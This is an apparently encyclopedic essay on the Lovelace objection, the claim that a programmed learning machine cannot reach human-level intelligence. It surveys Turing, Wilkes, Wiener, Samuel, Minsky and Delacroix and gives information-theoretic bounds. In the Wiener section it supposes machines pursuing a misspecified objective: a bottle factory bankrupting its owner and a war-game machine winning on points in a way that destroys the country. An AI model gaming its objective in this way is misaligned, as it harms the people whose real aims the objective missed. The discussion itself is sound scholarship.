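# Can a machine that only follows its program learn its way to human-level intelligence?

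## The objection and the proposal it is aimed at

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which people write programs that get better at a task by working through data, instead of writing out how to do the task. Most of what is now called artificial intelligence comes from it. Since the first electronic computers, some researchers have hoped that someone could write one learning procedure, start the machine, and let it reach human-level intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and do the range of intellectual tasks that people can. The objection is older than the electronic computer. Objectors argue that a computer does only what it is programmed to do, so it cannot arrive at an intelligence that no programmer gave it.

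### Lovelace's sentence and its later forms

Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, published the classic wording of the objection in 1843, in notes to her translation of an article on the Analytical Engine. Charles Babbage designed this mechanical general-purpose computer to take its instructions from punched cards, but he never completed it. Lovelace wanted to warn readers against exaggerating its powers. "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything," she wrote. It could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform." *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) quotes her with the original italics, on "originate" and on the words about ordering.

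Lovelace's claim is narrower than many later versions of it, and it does not contain the word "only". Elsewhere in her notes she wrote that the engine could solve a formula nobody had already worked out, as long as somebody knew the series of operations. She also expected it to reach results that people could hardly reach by hand. So she accepted that the machine could produce new results but denied that it could originate anything. Writers still dispute what origination requires, but it means at least producing something that the machine's makers neither put in nor foresaw.

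The modern form of the objection usually contains the word "only". The philosopher Mortimer Adler (2008) wrote in *The Challenge to the Computer* that "the programmed computer does only what it is programmed to do." But he was referring to completely programmed computers, which he distinguished from what he called robots, machines built to simulate human learning, problem-solving and discovery. His sentence by itself therefore does not apply to learning machines.

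Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play draughts, did not make that exception. He wrote in *Science* in September 1960 that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). If a machine seems to have intentions, Samuel argued, they are the programmer's own or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer also specified. By the 1970s the point was commonplace. Creative Computing (1977) treated it as a "familiar question" from readers whether a computer does exactly what people tell it to do and no more.

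### What a learning program contains

A program is the set of instructions, written by people or by another program, that determines what a computer does at each step. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the earliest programs in *Why People Think Computers Can’t* as little more than lists and loops of commands. Such languages, he wrote, "force you to imagine everything your program will do" from one moment to the next. Anyone who has programmed that way will find the objection natural. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon relaxed this requirement with their General Problem Solver, whose rules had the form "if the difference between what you have and what you want is of this kind, try this method". The program applied each rule when it was needed, so the programmers still had to write the rules but did not have to plan when each would be used.

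A learning algorithm is also a program, but its instructions change a system's stored numbers or rules in response to data or experience so that the system does a task better. The adjustable numbers are called parameters. Training changes the system to improve a score, called the objective, such as the number of games won or errors avoided. The result is a trained model, whose abilities come from parameter values that nobody wrote by hand.

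The smallest possible case has one parameter. Suppose a programmer wants to predict a number y from a number x, and decides that the prediction will always be w times x. The learning algorithm is one line:

w ← w + 0.1(y − wx)x

The machine subtracts its prediction wx from the right answer y, multiplies this error by x, and adds a tenth of the result to w. If w starts at 0 and the machine is repeatedly given the example x = 2 and y = 6, the first prediction is 0 and the error is 6, so w rises by 0.1 × 6 × 2, to 1.2. The second prediction is 2.4 and the error is 3.6, so w rises to 1.92. The third pass raises it to 2.35. Each pass removes 40% of the remaining distance to 3, so after n passes w equals 3(1 − 0.6ⁿ), which is about 2.98 after ten passes and 2.9999 after twenty.

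The objective is to make the squared error small. Half the squared error, ½(y − wx)², has the slope −(y − wx)x as w varies, and the rule moves w a short way down that slope each time. Programmers call this gradient descent. Training today's large models uses the same idea, with billions of parameters instead of one.

The number 3 appears nowhere in the program, and if the example is changed to x = 2 and y = 10, the same line of code settles on 5. But the programmer's choices still affect what the model learns. The example x = 2, y = 6 fits both "multiply by three" and "add four". For x = 10 those rules give 30 and 14, and the trained model will give 30 because the programmer allowed it only to multiply. Whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations to others that fit the same data is its inductive bias. The programmer also chose the step size of a tenth. With that step size and x =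 5, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and w never settles.

### The child machine and its successors

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of universal computing machines in the 1930s, wanted to use this kind of process as ambitiously as possible. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he suggested that the cortex of a human infant is an "unorganized machine" which education organises. He pointed out that human intelligence itself does not develop without suitable education. He also discussed simple artificial machines of this sort and how to train them with rewards and punishments.

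Two years later, Turing estimated how long it would take to write an adult mind by hand. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, recounts that Turing could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that some sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish the job if they never had to throw anything away. That comes to roughly a billion binary digits. Turing proposed instead to program an imitation of a child's mind and educate it to adulthood. He hoped that the child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that people would only have to write a short program. Hall calculates that if teaching the machine took about as much effort as teaching a child, the work would amount to less than 1% of the direct method. This holds even if one teacher works full time for twenty years, which is two-thirds of 1% of the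 3,000 years of labour that sixty people would put in over fifty years.

Turing expected the first child machine to be a poor one. An experimenter would try to teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another design. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection, and expected it to go faster because an experimenter who finds a weakness can look for its cause. He thought the machine would also need a language in which to receive instructions, because a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments can take in no more information than the number of them the teacher gives. He left open how much to build in at the start, from making the machine as simple as possible to giving it a complete system of logical inference. Stephen Muggleton, a computer scientist who works on learning with logic, reads Turing's paper as a fifty-year research programme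 and as the first major academic paper on the foundations of machine learning.

Maurice Wilkes, who directed the Mathematical Laboratory at Cambridge, saw that the programs of his day were far from this. In *Can Machines Think?*, an article for *The Spectator*, Wilkes (1951) sketched a program for translating Morse code that would get faster by counting the letters it met and looking for the most common ones first. It would slow down when given a message in another language, then speed up again as the counts changed. But it would fail on a text whose sentences alternated between two languages, unless the programmer had anticipated that case. Wilkes contrasted such programs with a "generalised" learning program, which would let a patient operator teach the machine any subject. The machine would print a response, the operator would approve or disapprove, and the program would keep modifying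 itself to win as much approval as possible. Wilkes knew of no detailed suggestion for how to write such a program.

Two years later, Wilkes (1953) returned to the idea in *Can Machines Think?*, an article in an engineering journal. He argued that the programmer of an ordinary learning program manages only "to program the action of the machine as it were at one remove", since he has already pictured in general terms everything the operator might teach. A generalised program would have to cope with lessons its programmer had never thought of. Wilkes thought this would take entirely new ideas, not just a longer version of the old programs, and he reported that progress seemed to have stopped. His closing paragraphs share a page with the beginning of "Computers and Automata" by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, so they are easy to mistake for Shannon's.

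Shannon's own article has a list of ways in which a game-playing machine might learn: by trial and error, by imitating a stronger opponent, by a teacher's approval or disapproval, and by analysing its own mistakes. Machines of this type reminded him of Mark Twain's remark about the weather, which everybody talks about and nobody does anything about. (The method that later became best known is self-play, in which a system learns a game from games against copies of itself.)

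The most explicit recent version of the proposal is Pedro Domingos's book *The Master Algorithm* (2015). Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, describes five schools in his field, modelled on logical induction, the connections of the brain, natural selection, probability and reasoning by analogy. He argues that a single algorithm, a universal learner, could unite what is right in all five and, given enough data, learn anything that can be learned. He does not claim to have this algorithm, but he offers his own method, which combines logic with probability, as a step towards it.

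All these proposals depend on bootstrapping, in which the machine starts from a small program, learns, and uses what it has learned to learn better. Hall records that many researchers in AI and cognitive science came to call the unlimited version of this the "bootstrap fallacy", after decades in which learning programs improved for a while and then stopped improving. He also separates the claim that a machine can reach human-level intelligence from the claim that it can improve itself without limit, which critics can easily confuse. A machine might reach the human level and stop there, so someone who doubts unlimited self-improvement need not doubt human-level machines.

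### The argument in steps

Written out, the objection has four premises.

1. A machine does only what its program specifies.
2. A program contains only what its authors put into it.
3. Human-level intelligence needs knowledge and abilities that nobody put in.
4. A learning algorithm is one more program, so premises 1 and 2 hold for it too.

The fourth premise extends the argument to Turing's child machine. Without it, someone who believes in learning machines could accept the first three and reply that the machine will learn the missing knowledge itself.

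People draw three different conclusions from these premises, and often shift between them without saying so. The strongest is that no machine that follows a program can ever have human-level intelligence. The second is that a machine might get there, but one learning algorithm would not be enough. It would need several, or a good deal of structure that people design for particular kinds of task. The third is that a machine could not get there unless people kept choosing its data, setting its objectives and repairing its faults. The first conclusion would settle the other two, but neither of them would establish the first. Even extensive evidence that engineers do most of the work would not show that a human-level machine is impossible.

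Premise 1 describes how computers operate, and people on both sides accept it. Bertram Raphael (1977), in *The Best of Creative Computing Volume 2*, agrees that it is literally true unless a circuit fails, but denies that it places any real restriction on a computer's intelligence. The dispute is therefore mainly about what follows from obeying a program, a conceptual question that experiments can do little to settle. Turing's replies to Lovelace address this question.

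Premise 2 depends on what "put in" means. The objector can say that the 3 in the one-parameter example was there from the start, as 6 divided by 2, and that whoever supplied the example supplied the answer. A defender of learning machines can reply that nobody wrote the 3 and that the programmer need not have known it. Conceptual arguments, tests of originality, and experiments on what a machine can still do with almost no human data all bear on this premise. Sylvie Delacroix presents a current version of it in *Computing machinery, surprises and originality*. She accepts that learning machines have "operational" autonomy, the kind a pupil has after mastering long division, but holds that origination requires "creative" autonomy, the ability to reinterpret the expectations one has been given.

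Premise 3 concerns what intelligence consists of, and the evidence for it comes from brains and from attempts to write knowledge down. The computer scientist Peter Denning defends a strong version of it, according to SciTechDaily's *Why AI May Never Reach Human Intelligence*. He argues that much of what people know is tacit, as when a virtuoso can play the violin but cannot tell a pupil how. He cites the failure of Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to record common sense as explicit statements. After forty years it held 25 million entries, which Denning judges still did not give expert systems the common sense they needed. Turing had wanted a child machine because writing an adult mind by hand looked hopeless, so he and Denning largely agree about the limits of that approach. But Denning also argues that machine learning fails to capture tacit knowledge.

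That further step belongs with premise 4, which concerns whether learning gives a program anything its author's instructions did not already settle. Mathematicians have proved theorems about what learning algorithms can and cannot do, including limits on universal learners. There are also tests meant to distinguish genuine learning from the mere adjustment of numbers, and trials of programs designed to improve their own learning, which come closest to what Wilkes asked for. AI developers' records of their own work show who chose the data and the objectives, and how often somebody had to step in, so they bear more on the claim that the machine could not do it without people than on any premise.

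## What "doing only what it is told" implies

Whether the objection succeeds depends largely on what "told" means. It can mean that programmers *specified* what the machine does, so that their program and its data cause every step. It can also mean that they *foresaw* the result, or that they *intended* it. People who argue about the objection often switch between these meanings without noticing.

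Even in very small programs, specifying the steps, intending the result and foreseeing it are different things. In a passage about search methods, Turing gave the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A program can start at 51, square the sum of the digits, compare the result with the number, and move to the next number if they differ. It succeeds on its 31st attempt, at 81, because 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. The programmers specified every step and intended the machine to find such a number, but they need not have known that it would be 81. With an ordinary bug, programmers specify a step but neither intend nor foresee what it will do. This happens in the one-parameter learning program when x = 5 and each correction makes w swing further from the answer. Programmers can also foresee a result without intending it, as when they know that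 a long calculation will heat the room.

If "told" means specified, the objection is true. An essay in The American Scholar restates it in almost exactly Lovelace's words, and supports it by pointing out that a computer must translate every instruction into elementary operations on bits before carrying it out. This applies to learning programs as much as to any others. Adding a random element, as Turing recommended for learning machines, changes little, because the programmers still specify when the machine draws a random number and how it uses that number.

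But the fact that programmers specify what a machine does is not enough to show that it cannot have an intelligence they did not give it. The objector must also assume that whoever specifies a procedure already has whatever it will produce. The search for 81 is a counterexample if "has" means "knows", and every bug is one if it means "wants", since a bug is behavior the programmer specified but did not want.

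The objector might say that the programmers put 81 in implicitly, since their instructions determined it. In that sense, though, anyone who writes down Euclid's axioms has put in every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved yet. A limit that allows a machine to produce unknown theorems is much weaker than the one the objector had in mind.

### Turing's replies

Turing began his 1950 reply to Lovelace by quoting the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had written in 1949 that her words did not rule out electronic equipment that could learn or "think for itself". Turing agreed that she had not shown this to be impossible. He thought the evidence she had gave her no reason to believe that machines could do it.

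Turing also argued from universality. The Analytical Engine was a universal digital computer, so with enough storage and speed, a programmer could have made it mimic any other digital machine. If any digital machine can learn in Hartree's sense, then in a sense the Engine could have too, though Lovelace and Babbage probably didn't think of this. Turing did not claim to have shown that such a machine exists. But anyone who accepts that a modern computer can originate things must also accept that Babbage's design could have done so in principle.

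Turing then answered two variants of the objection. The first was that a machine can "never do anything really new". He asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching, or come from following well-known general principles. The second was that a machine can never take us by surprise, which he thought was a better variant because he could meet it directly. Machines surprised him frequently, mostly because he calculated what to expect in a hurry. He would assume that the voltage was the same at two points, forget the assumption, and be surprised by the result of the experiment.

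This reply is weak as it stands, because a surprise caused by careless arithmetic is better evidence about the person than about the machine. Turing expected critics to object in a similar way and to attribute the surprise to a creative mental act of his own. He answered that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act. His answer removes one reason for treating machines differently, but it does not show that the machine contributed anything.

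Turing's next point is much stronger. He thought the critics relied on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone. They assume that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences, and so they see "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences". The objection depends on this assumption to conclude that whoever specifies a program can foresee everything it will do. But the assumption is false of every human mind. Mathematicians who know the axioms of a subject can spend their lives working out what follows from them.

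Turing gave an example of a program whose replies are hard to predict, although he used it against a different objection, that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers all their behaviour. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they had not tried. Listing every answer at two seconds each would take roughly 600 million years. But someone who had the program could work out any answer slowly by hand. The example therefore shows that a short program can be unpredictable to people who see only its replies, and only the argument about consequences explains how its author can also fail to predict what it does.

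The last of these replies compares a machine to an atomic pile, as early nuclear reactors were called. Turing wrote that, on Lovelace's picture, a machine given an idea responds and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. When a neutron enters a pile below the critical size, the disturbance also dies away, but in a large enough pile it grows. Turing thought most human minds are "subcritical", producing on average less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a smallish proportion turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether anyone could make a machine that does the same.

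Suppose each idea leads on average to k further ideas, each of those to k more, and so on. If k is below 1, a single idea produces a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) ideas, which is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. If k is 1.1, the total grows without limit, and the fiftieth round alone adds about 117 ideas. A person could therefore have supplied the first idea, as the objector insists, without limiting how many follow. Whether any machine has a k above 1 is a factual question that the comparison does not answer. Turing admitted this, and called such passages "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than convincing arguments.

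Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, sees something like Turing's critical size in transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Some of their skills, such as addition, appear suddenly once the model and its training data reach a certain scale. The match is looser than it sounds, because Turing was asking whether one idea sets off others, not how large a model must be before it gets sums right. Gonçalves points out that such jumps typically come from all-or-nothing scoring, as when the answer to a sum is marked either right or wrong.

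### Learning, and what would count as cheating

In his discussion of Lovelace, Turing said he would return to the whole question under the heading of learning machines, because learning seems to raise a paradox. A machine's rules are supposed to describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it, so it is hard to see how they could change. Turing replied that the rules that change are of a "less pretentious kind", valid only for a time. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, which stays the same while legislators pass and repeal ordinary laws according to its rules. In the one-parameter program, the line of code corresponds to the Constitution and w to the laws.

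A learning algorithm is a program whose rules stay fixed, but the machine's behaviour at any moment also depends on what it has learned. Turing expected the machine's teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

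In *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, the philosopher Darren Abramson (2008) argues that Turing's learning machines matter as an answer to Lovelace. He thinks readers have often wrongly connected them with the "mathematical objection", which starts from theorems about the limits of formal systems. He also argues that this reading brings out a substantive thesis about the nature of mind that earlier readers had missed. The layout of Turing's paper supports the link to Lovelace. Turing promised to return to her objection in the section on learning machines, opened that section with it, and quoted it again after explaining how little the teacher would know. Abramson's reading also helps explain why Turing's reply about surprise seems so slight, since Turing gave it before introducing the machines that he thought answered her properly.

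Turing thought a machine had to do more than surprise its makers to count as intelligent. He wrote that most of the programs people could put into a machine would make it do something that looks completely random or that nobody can make sense of. He took intelligent behaviour to be a departure from the complete discipline of ordinary calculation, but one slight enough to avoid randomness and pointless loops.

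Turing (1951) was stricter still in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. In the passages that Gonçalves quotes, Turing said that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well on any range of tests, but that this would hardly be adequate proof. The machine would give itself away by repeating the same kind of mistake, unable to correct itself. A machine that started out simple and became more elaborate through experience would be far more impressive, and a teacher could speed this up by choosing the experiences well.

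But Turing warned that a teacher could arrange the machine's experiences so that they automatically built it into a form the teacher had planned in advance. He called this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. Turing concedes a good deal to the objector here, because people can then put their own intelligence into a machine through its data as well as through its program. Learning does not answer Lovelace if the teacher decided beforehand exactly what the machine would become.

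Turing's rule is hard to apply. He allowed a teacher to select a machine's experiences but not to select them to produce a known structure, and many cases fall in between. Gonçalves argues that transformers come close enough to Turing's "adequate proof" because they begin with a relatively simple logical structure and improve by learning, without preprogramming. Nobody plans the values of their parameters, but a model that learns from human writing receives a great deal of finished human thought, and its makers intend it to pick much of this up. They therefore plan many of the model's abilities without planning its structure. Turing's remark does not settle whether this is education or cheating, and the answer may differ from one ability to another.

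### Surprise and origination

Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics, makes a more basic objection in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021). She argues that Turing lost something important when he replaced Lovelace's question of whether a machine can originate anything with the question of whether it can surprise us. Her example is move 37, played in a match by AlphaGo, a program that had learned to play Go. The move was one of many that the rules allowed, in a game with roughly 10¹⁷⁰ possibilities. No expert had anticipated it, because it went against strategic assumptions that Go experts shared. The move itself did not surprise people without those assumptions, although they may have been surprised that a machine could surprise the experts.

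The same move therefore astonished some people and seemed unremarkable to others, but this made it no more or less original. Surprise depends on what the observer expected. A coin that comes up heads twenty times in a row will surprise everybody without originating anything. Delacroix is right about this, so surprise is not evidence of origination. This does not affect Turing's argument about consequences, which concerns what a programmer can know, not whether anyone is surprised.

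She then argues that AlphaGo lacked a kind of autonomy that people have. People grow up with social and cultural expectations, and to originate something they have to interpret those expectations in a way that lets them challenge them and still be understood by others. Following the philosopher Margaret Boden, she distinguishes this from "fantastic" autonomy, which is making something new without any prior rules, and which she thinks is much easier. She also reverses Turing's question, asking whether a learning machine can itself be surprised in the way that leads a person to rethink what they had taken for granted.

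Delacroix wrote in 2021, before conversational language models were in wide use, that the learning machines of the time "arguably" lack these abilities. She gave reasons rather than test results. Her standard is also so demanding that a machine could do much of what people do without meeting it, since on most days a person can prove theorems, diagnose illnesses and run a company without challenging the expectations of their culture. But people can challenge those expectations, and a machine that never could would lack part of human-level intelligence. Other researchers have tried to measure origination with the Lovelace Test and its successors.

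### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

The best-known dispute over these meanings took place in the journal *Science*. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), began it in May 1960 with *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He urged readers to reject completely the assumption that machines cannot have any originality. He thought it was false, and dangerous because people took it to mean they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

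Wiener's evidence came from game-playing machines. The simplest kind gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as the pieces won or lost and how freely the pieces can move, and chooses the move with the highest total. An opponent soon notices how rigid it is. A learning machine stops from time to time to review the games it has played and work out which weights would have fitted the won games better than the lost ones. It then plays with the new weights, and tricks that used to beat it may stop working. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such machines could clearly beat their programmers at draughts. They were still clumsy in the endgame and could consider only the factors that the programmer had listed, but he thought that their tactics, and even the detailed weighting of their strategy, showed originality.

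Wiener did not deny that programs specify what machines do, and he accepted that we may eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine we can build. But he argued that a machine can finish its task long before anybody understands how it works, and by then criticism is useless. When he wrote that machines escape their makers' control, he meant that the makers cannot foresee quickly enough what the machines will do, which can happen without any mysterious source of freedom.

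He also warns that a machine's program may not match what people intend. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may make so many unsaleable bottles that its owner is bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on a war game whose scoring does not match what the country wants may win on points in a way that destroys the country. In both examples, the machine causes the disaster by doing exactly what its program specifies.

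Samuel replied that September. He had written the most famous of these programs, and in 1959 he had reported that it could learn in 8 or 10 hours to play better draughts than he could. Yet he insisted that nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in. In the extracts that Today in Science History prints, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and cannot do anything until someone has told it how to proceed.

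Samuel's reply makes most sense as a claim about where a machine's goals come from. He cannot have meant that he foresaw the winning moves, since his program outplayed him. He had given the program the aim of winning, and any lesser aims it seemed to have, such as getting a piece to the far side of the board, followed from that aim by rules he had also specified. This is reasonable for his draughts program, but a programmer would not necessarily approve of the lesser aims, as Wiener's bottle factory shows. By tracing them all to the programmer's intentions, Samuel blurred the difference between what programmers wrote and what they wanted.

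Samuel concluded that anyone who disagreed with him must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and that people's actions are "as mechanical as the machine's." It would take magic for a machine to take steps that neither its program nor its data caused, but Wiener never claimed that this happens. He said that machines produce strategies that their designers did not foresee and might not want, and Samuel's program shows that unforeseen strategies can arise without magic.

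The other half of the dilemma has two problems. First, a person can consistently believe that humans have a will that is not mechanical, that machines have no will, and that machines still work out things their programmers could not. Magic and a mechanical will are therefore not the only options. Second, Samuel assumed that if our actions are mechanical, our will must be an illusion. Many philosophers, known as compatibilists, deny this. They hold that people act of their own will when they act on their own reasons and desires, even if those have causes from before they were born. Compatibilists may be wrong, but Samuel gave no argument against them.

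Samuel and Wiener disagreed less about what machines could do than their exchange suggests. Commenting on one of Wiener's earlier papers in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) recalled that in 1952 Wiener had expected computers to remain severely limited and had seen their dangers as no more than "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings." That view was close to the one Samuel defended against him eight years later. Samuel thought Wiener had been wrong to treat difficult tasks as impossible, and pointed to chips that would soon hold a million circuit elements. But he still described Wiener's later fears as "largely unjustified". Samuel was optimistic about what computers could do but did not believe they would ever have purposes of their own, so it is a mistake to use his 1960 sentence as evidence that machines cannot become intelligent.

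### Searching for what nobody knows

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky wrote that a computer can do only what it is told "in a sense", but that people can program it to search for the solution to a problem they do not know how to solve. They specify the search without foreseeing the solution, and need only some way to check a proposed answer. The search for 81 works this way, and a search for a perfect strategy at chess could too, in principle.

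Searching every possibility can take far too long. Minsky put the number of move choices in a complete search at about 10⁴⁰ for draughts and 10¹²⁰ for chess. A machine that examined a trillion choices a second would need about 3 × 10²⁰ years for draughts alone. Programmers therefore have to find ways to narrow the search. One is hill-climbing, in which the machine changes each of its settings a little to find the direction that raises its score fastest, moves that way and repeats. Gradient descent works the same way, except that it lowers an error instead of raising a score. A hill-climber can get stuck on a small peak, but Minsky thought that in really hard problems the greater difficulty was finding any significant peak. Much of the landscape is flat, so most small changes don't affect the score and the machine keeps changing its settings without learning anything.

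For this reason, Minsky doubted that any one simple mechanism would lead to an efficient and general problem-solver, and expected an intelligent machine to need a variety of mechanisms arranged in hierarchies. He rejected the conclusion that programmed machines cannot be intelligent, but held something like the view that one learning algorithm would not be enough. He based this second view on his experience with the search problems of his time and did not offer a proof. The success of gradient descent since then makes the view important to test.

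By 1982, Minsky had lost patience with the objection that computers do only what they are told. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, he distinguished what is impossible for a machine from what is hard for people to imagine. He described programs that would remember much of their past and look for the methods that had worked best on similar problems. He wrote that "it makes no sense at all" to say such programs do only what they are told, because the programmer knows so little about what situations they will meet or what they will remember. This shows that the programmer cannot foresee what the program will do, but not that the program fails to specify it. Minsky was closer to the truth in 1961, when he qualified the claim with "in a sense".

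The most quoted reply, which is right, is that the statement that computers can do only what they are programmed to do is obvious and true, but "supports none of the implications that are commonly drawn from it." Creative Computing's *Can Computers Think?* (1977) attributes these words to "a well-known researcher", and people usually credit them to Herbert Simon, one of the creators of the General Problem Solver. The article then argues against two of those implications, that a computer can be no more intelligent than its programmer and that the programmer can accurately predict what it will do. Both assume that someone who can write general instructions for adapting to circumstances can also understand what those instructions will lead to after millions of operations, and that this person could carry out the same operations equally well in their own head.

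A machine's program does limit what it can learn, even when nobody foresees what it will learn within those limits. A machine programmed only to multiply will never learn to add four, however many examples it sees. To show that human-level intelligence lies outside a machine's limits, an objector needs an argument about its particular program, not just the fact that it follows one.

### The parity reply

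Several of these writers also argue that the objection, if it worked, would apply to people. Simon, who gives the fullest version, argues that a human being can think, learn and create because of a "program" that biology supplies, together with the changes from interacting with the world after birth. Nobody chooses their genes or their upbringing. If having your starting point and experiences fixed by something else rules out real intelligence, then nobody has it. Minsky made the same point when he wrote that the sceptics' arguments imply that ordinary people cannot think either.

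The parity reply is that the objection proves too much. It gives no reason to think that any actual machine will become intelligent. It also depends on the assumption that people are the products of their biology and experience, which is the part objectors have usually attacked.

One answer is that people are not governed by rules the way machines are. No one can write down what a person should do in every possible situation. Turing agreed, but he distinguished rules of conduct, such as "stop at red lights", from laws of behaviour, such as that a person will squeak if you pinch them. People could lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still be governed by complete laws of behaviour, and Turing knew of no circumstances in which scientists could say they had searched enough to rule such laws out. Someone might argue instead that chance in the brain sets people apart, but programmers can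 give a machine random numbers too. Minsky also observed that chance would not explain why creative people are so consistent.

A second answer is that programs, unlike genes, have authors. When a chess program wins, we can trace its skill back to people who already understood something about chess, whereas evolution involved no understanding. On this view the machine's intelligence, unlike ours, is borrowed. This difference matters for deciding who deserves credit, but it is hard to see why it should limit what the machine can do. If a process with no understanding produced human intelligence, the designers' understanding can hardly be what prevents a machine from having any of its own. The answer better supports the claim that machines could not reach human-level intelligence without people, since it draws attention to how much of the work programmers have done.

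Delacroix gives the most interesting answer, because she accepts in her Ada Lovelace Institute essay that the norms and expectations we grow up with mould us. She writes that we can still set in motion events that change our own attitudes and aspirations. For example, a person brought up to value obedience can come to reject it. The one-parameter program can change w, but it has no way to reject squared error as its objective.

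A defender of parity will say that our ability to question our upbringing must also have come from our biology and experience, since it has no other possible source. The question is then whether a program could have this ability too. Nothing about programs in general prevents one from altering its own goals. Turing expected machines to modify their own programs "in the near future", but he had in mind changes that would help them achieve some purpose more effectively, which is less than Delacroix asks for. Her answer is therefore strongest as a claim about the systems people have built so far, and evidence about later systems could overturn it.

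Appealing to parity with humans also limits what a defender of learning machines can claim. Humans don't reach adult intelligence alone. They inherit a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and they spend their childhood among adults who talk to them, correct them and teach them most of what they will ever know. A defender who appeals to parity can fairly ask for the machine to have teachers too, but can't then claim that it reached human-level intelligence by itself.

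## What mathematics rules out and what it allows

Mathematicians have proved versions of two of the objector's claims. One theorem, from information theory, corresponds to Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in. The other, from learning theory, corresponds to the claim that no single algorithm can learn everything. Both theorems are too weak to support the objection.

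### How much a program can put out

Comparing what goes into a machine with what comes out requires a way to measure both. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The complexity of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A million repetitions of "01" have a low complexity because a one-line program can print them. The first million binary digits of π look patternless, but they also have a low complexity because a short program can compute them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than the full list can print them. Most strings are also nearly impossible to shorten, because there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in a thousand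 has a description that saves more than ten bits.

Now suppose a machine runs a program on some data. Anyone can describe its output by handing over the program and the data, so

K(output) ≤ length of program + length of data + c

where c is a small constant that covers the instruction to run one on the other. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the limit in the form K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, for a program f and data x.

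A learning program of 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters of code, may run for years without outside input and fill a trillion parameters, but the complexity of the trained model will stay at about 10,000 bits. (If somebody chooses when to stop the program, that choice is also input, but picking one step out of a trillion adds only about 40 bits.) In this sense Samuel was right, and a closed program adds no information.

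Each bit of data raises the bound by one bit, so if the same program reads a terabyte of text, the bound on the trained model rises to about eight trillion bits. The increase is the same whether the programmer wrote the data, strangers wrote it or a camera recorded it. The bound therefore supports the objector's second premise, that a program contains only what its authors put into it, but it does not limit a machine that also learns from the world, as Turing intended his child machine to learn from its teachers.

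Even for a sealed machine, the objector would have to show that human-level intelligence has a higher complexity than the program. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that for any fixed set of axioms there is a number L such that nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular string has a complexity above L, even though nearly all strings do. Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand bits. A full description of somebody's brain may have a complexity of trillions of bits, but nobody could prove from such axioms that no program a few thousand bits long prints it. This is no reason to believe that so short a program exists, but it means the objector cannot get a proof of impossibility from the bound.

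Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. A program that takes a billion years to print x counts as a description of x, just like one that takes a second. So someone can know a short program without knowing what it will print. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. There is no general shortcut for finding out what programs do, and for some, the best known method is to run them.

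### What a closed machine cannot find out

Shannon's theory measures information differently, by how much a message reduces uncertainty. The mutual information I(X; W) is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about W. Let W be some fact about the world, X the data that a machine has about it, and Y anything the machine computes from X without looking at W again. The data-processing inequality is

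I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

Suppose a witness who is right 90% of the time reports the result of a fair coin toss. The result carries one bit of information, and the report contains about 0.53 bits of it. A machine can copy the report, analyse it or write about it at any length, but nothing it produces from the report will contain more information about the toss than the report does.

This theorem limits what a machine can learn by itself. A machine without any data about the Mongolian language cannot work out Mongolian vocabulary by thinking, and neither can a person. When a model trains on text that it generated itself, the text contains no facts about the world beyond those the model had already taken from its data.

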